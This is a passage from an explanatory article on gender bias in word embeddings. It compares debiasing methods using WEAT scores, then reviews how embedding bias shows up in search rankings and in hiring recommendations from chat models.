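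Their own method changes the co-occurrence counts before training. Suppose "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and writers call 3% of the men and 1% of the women handsome. The rate for all engineers is then 2.33%. If half the engineers were women, it would be 2%, so the method multiplies the count for "engineer" and "handsome" by 6/7.

They compared this with swapping gendered words in the corpus, such as "he" and "she". The table gives the median WEAT effect size over ten training runs for Hosoda and Stone's masculine and feminine trait adjectives.

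| Test | Original | Words swapped | Counts adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts with gender terms | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.20 |
| Science and arts with gender terms | 0.89 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| Professions with adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics and arts with adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Science and arts with adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

Both methods greatly changed the associations with gender terms, and swapping words reversed them. The associations with trait adjectives mostly remained. Adjusting the counts reduced them somewhat, but their ranges over the ten runs overlapped with the original ranges.

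Some of the remaining association reflects what the words mean rather than a gender stereotype. For example, the feminine adjectives include "sympathetic" and the female-dominated professions include "therapist", but those two words would be close even if every therapist were a man. No method can remove this effect entirely without damaging the meaning of the words.

A lower WEAT score is also weak evidence that debiasing has made a language model fairer. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, in which a measure of the model's internal representations showed the effect of debiasing more faithfully than WEAT did.

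### Search results

The geometry of word embeddings directly determines the results of a search engine that ranks documents by the cosine between their vectors and the query's. Fabris and colleagues measured how this affects gender stereotypes in search results, using 249 queries and about 528,000 news documents. They averaged the gender scores of the words in each query and in the documents it returned, then fitted a line relating the two. A steeper slope means that female-leaning queries return more female-leaning documents, and male-leaning queries more male-leaning ones.

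Some slope is unavoidable, because a good answer to a query about pregnancy will use words associated with women. A perfect engine, which returned only the documents that human assessors had judged relevant, had a slope of 0.085. Three keyword-based engines had similar slopes, from 0.089 to 0.095. A simple engine that compared word2vec vectors had a slope of 0.16, and it also returned more documents that mostly mentioned men when the query leaned male.

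Removing the gender axis reduced the simple engine's slope only to 0.14. A neural engine called MatchPyramid had a lower slope, 0.090, without that removal. It used the same word2vec vectors but learned from examples which documents were relevant. Even in search, a biased embedding need not produce biased rankings if the rest of the system learns to give gender associations little weight.

The study found that some ranking methods return more stereotypical text, but it didn't test any users, so it doesn't show that this text makes readers' views more stereotyped. The researchers cite an experiment in which changing the share of women in image results for a job changed people's estimates of how many women did it. That makes harm plausible, but pictures of workers differ greatly from adjectives in news articles. The word scores are also noisy, and the query "child labor" was scored as one of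 the most female, apparently because "labor" also means giving birth.

### Hiring

The evidence on hiring is closer to a real decision, but still incomplete. Kitahara and Yamaguchi show that small chat models give different job recommendations to women and men who are otherwise identical. They infer that real candidates could lose opportunities. They acknowledge that the effects would probably be smaller with a full CV, because their prompts stated gender outright and included no qualifications. The results also may not hold for larger models.

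In an experiment with 528 people, participants screening CVs followed a biased system's recommendations up to 90% of the time. If recruiters do the same at work, human review won't reliably correct a model's mistakes. However, the experiment concerned race rather than gender, and nobody has traced a lost job to the position of "ambitious" or "gentle" in an embedding.

An employer can check its own system without settling that question. It can submit the same CVs with only the gender changed, vary the wording of the job posting, and compare the scores.
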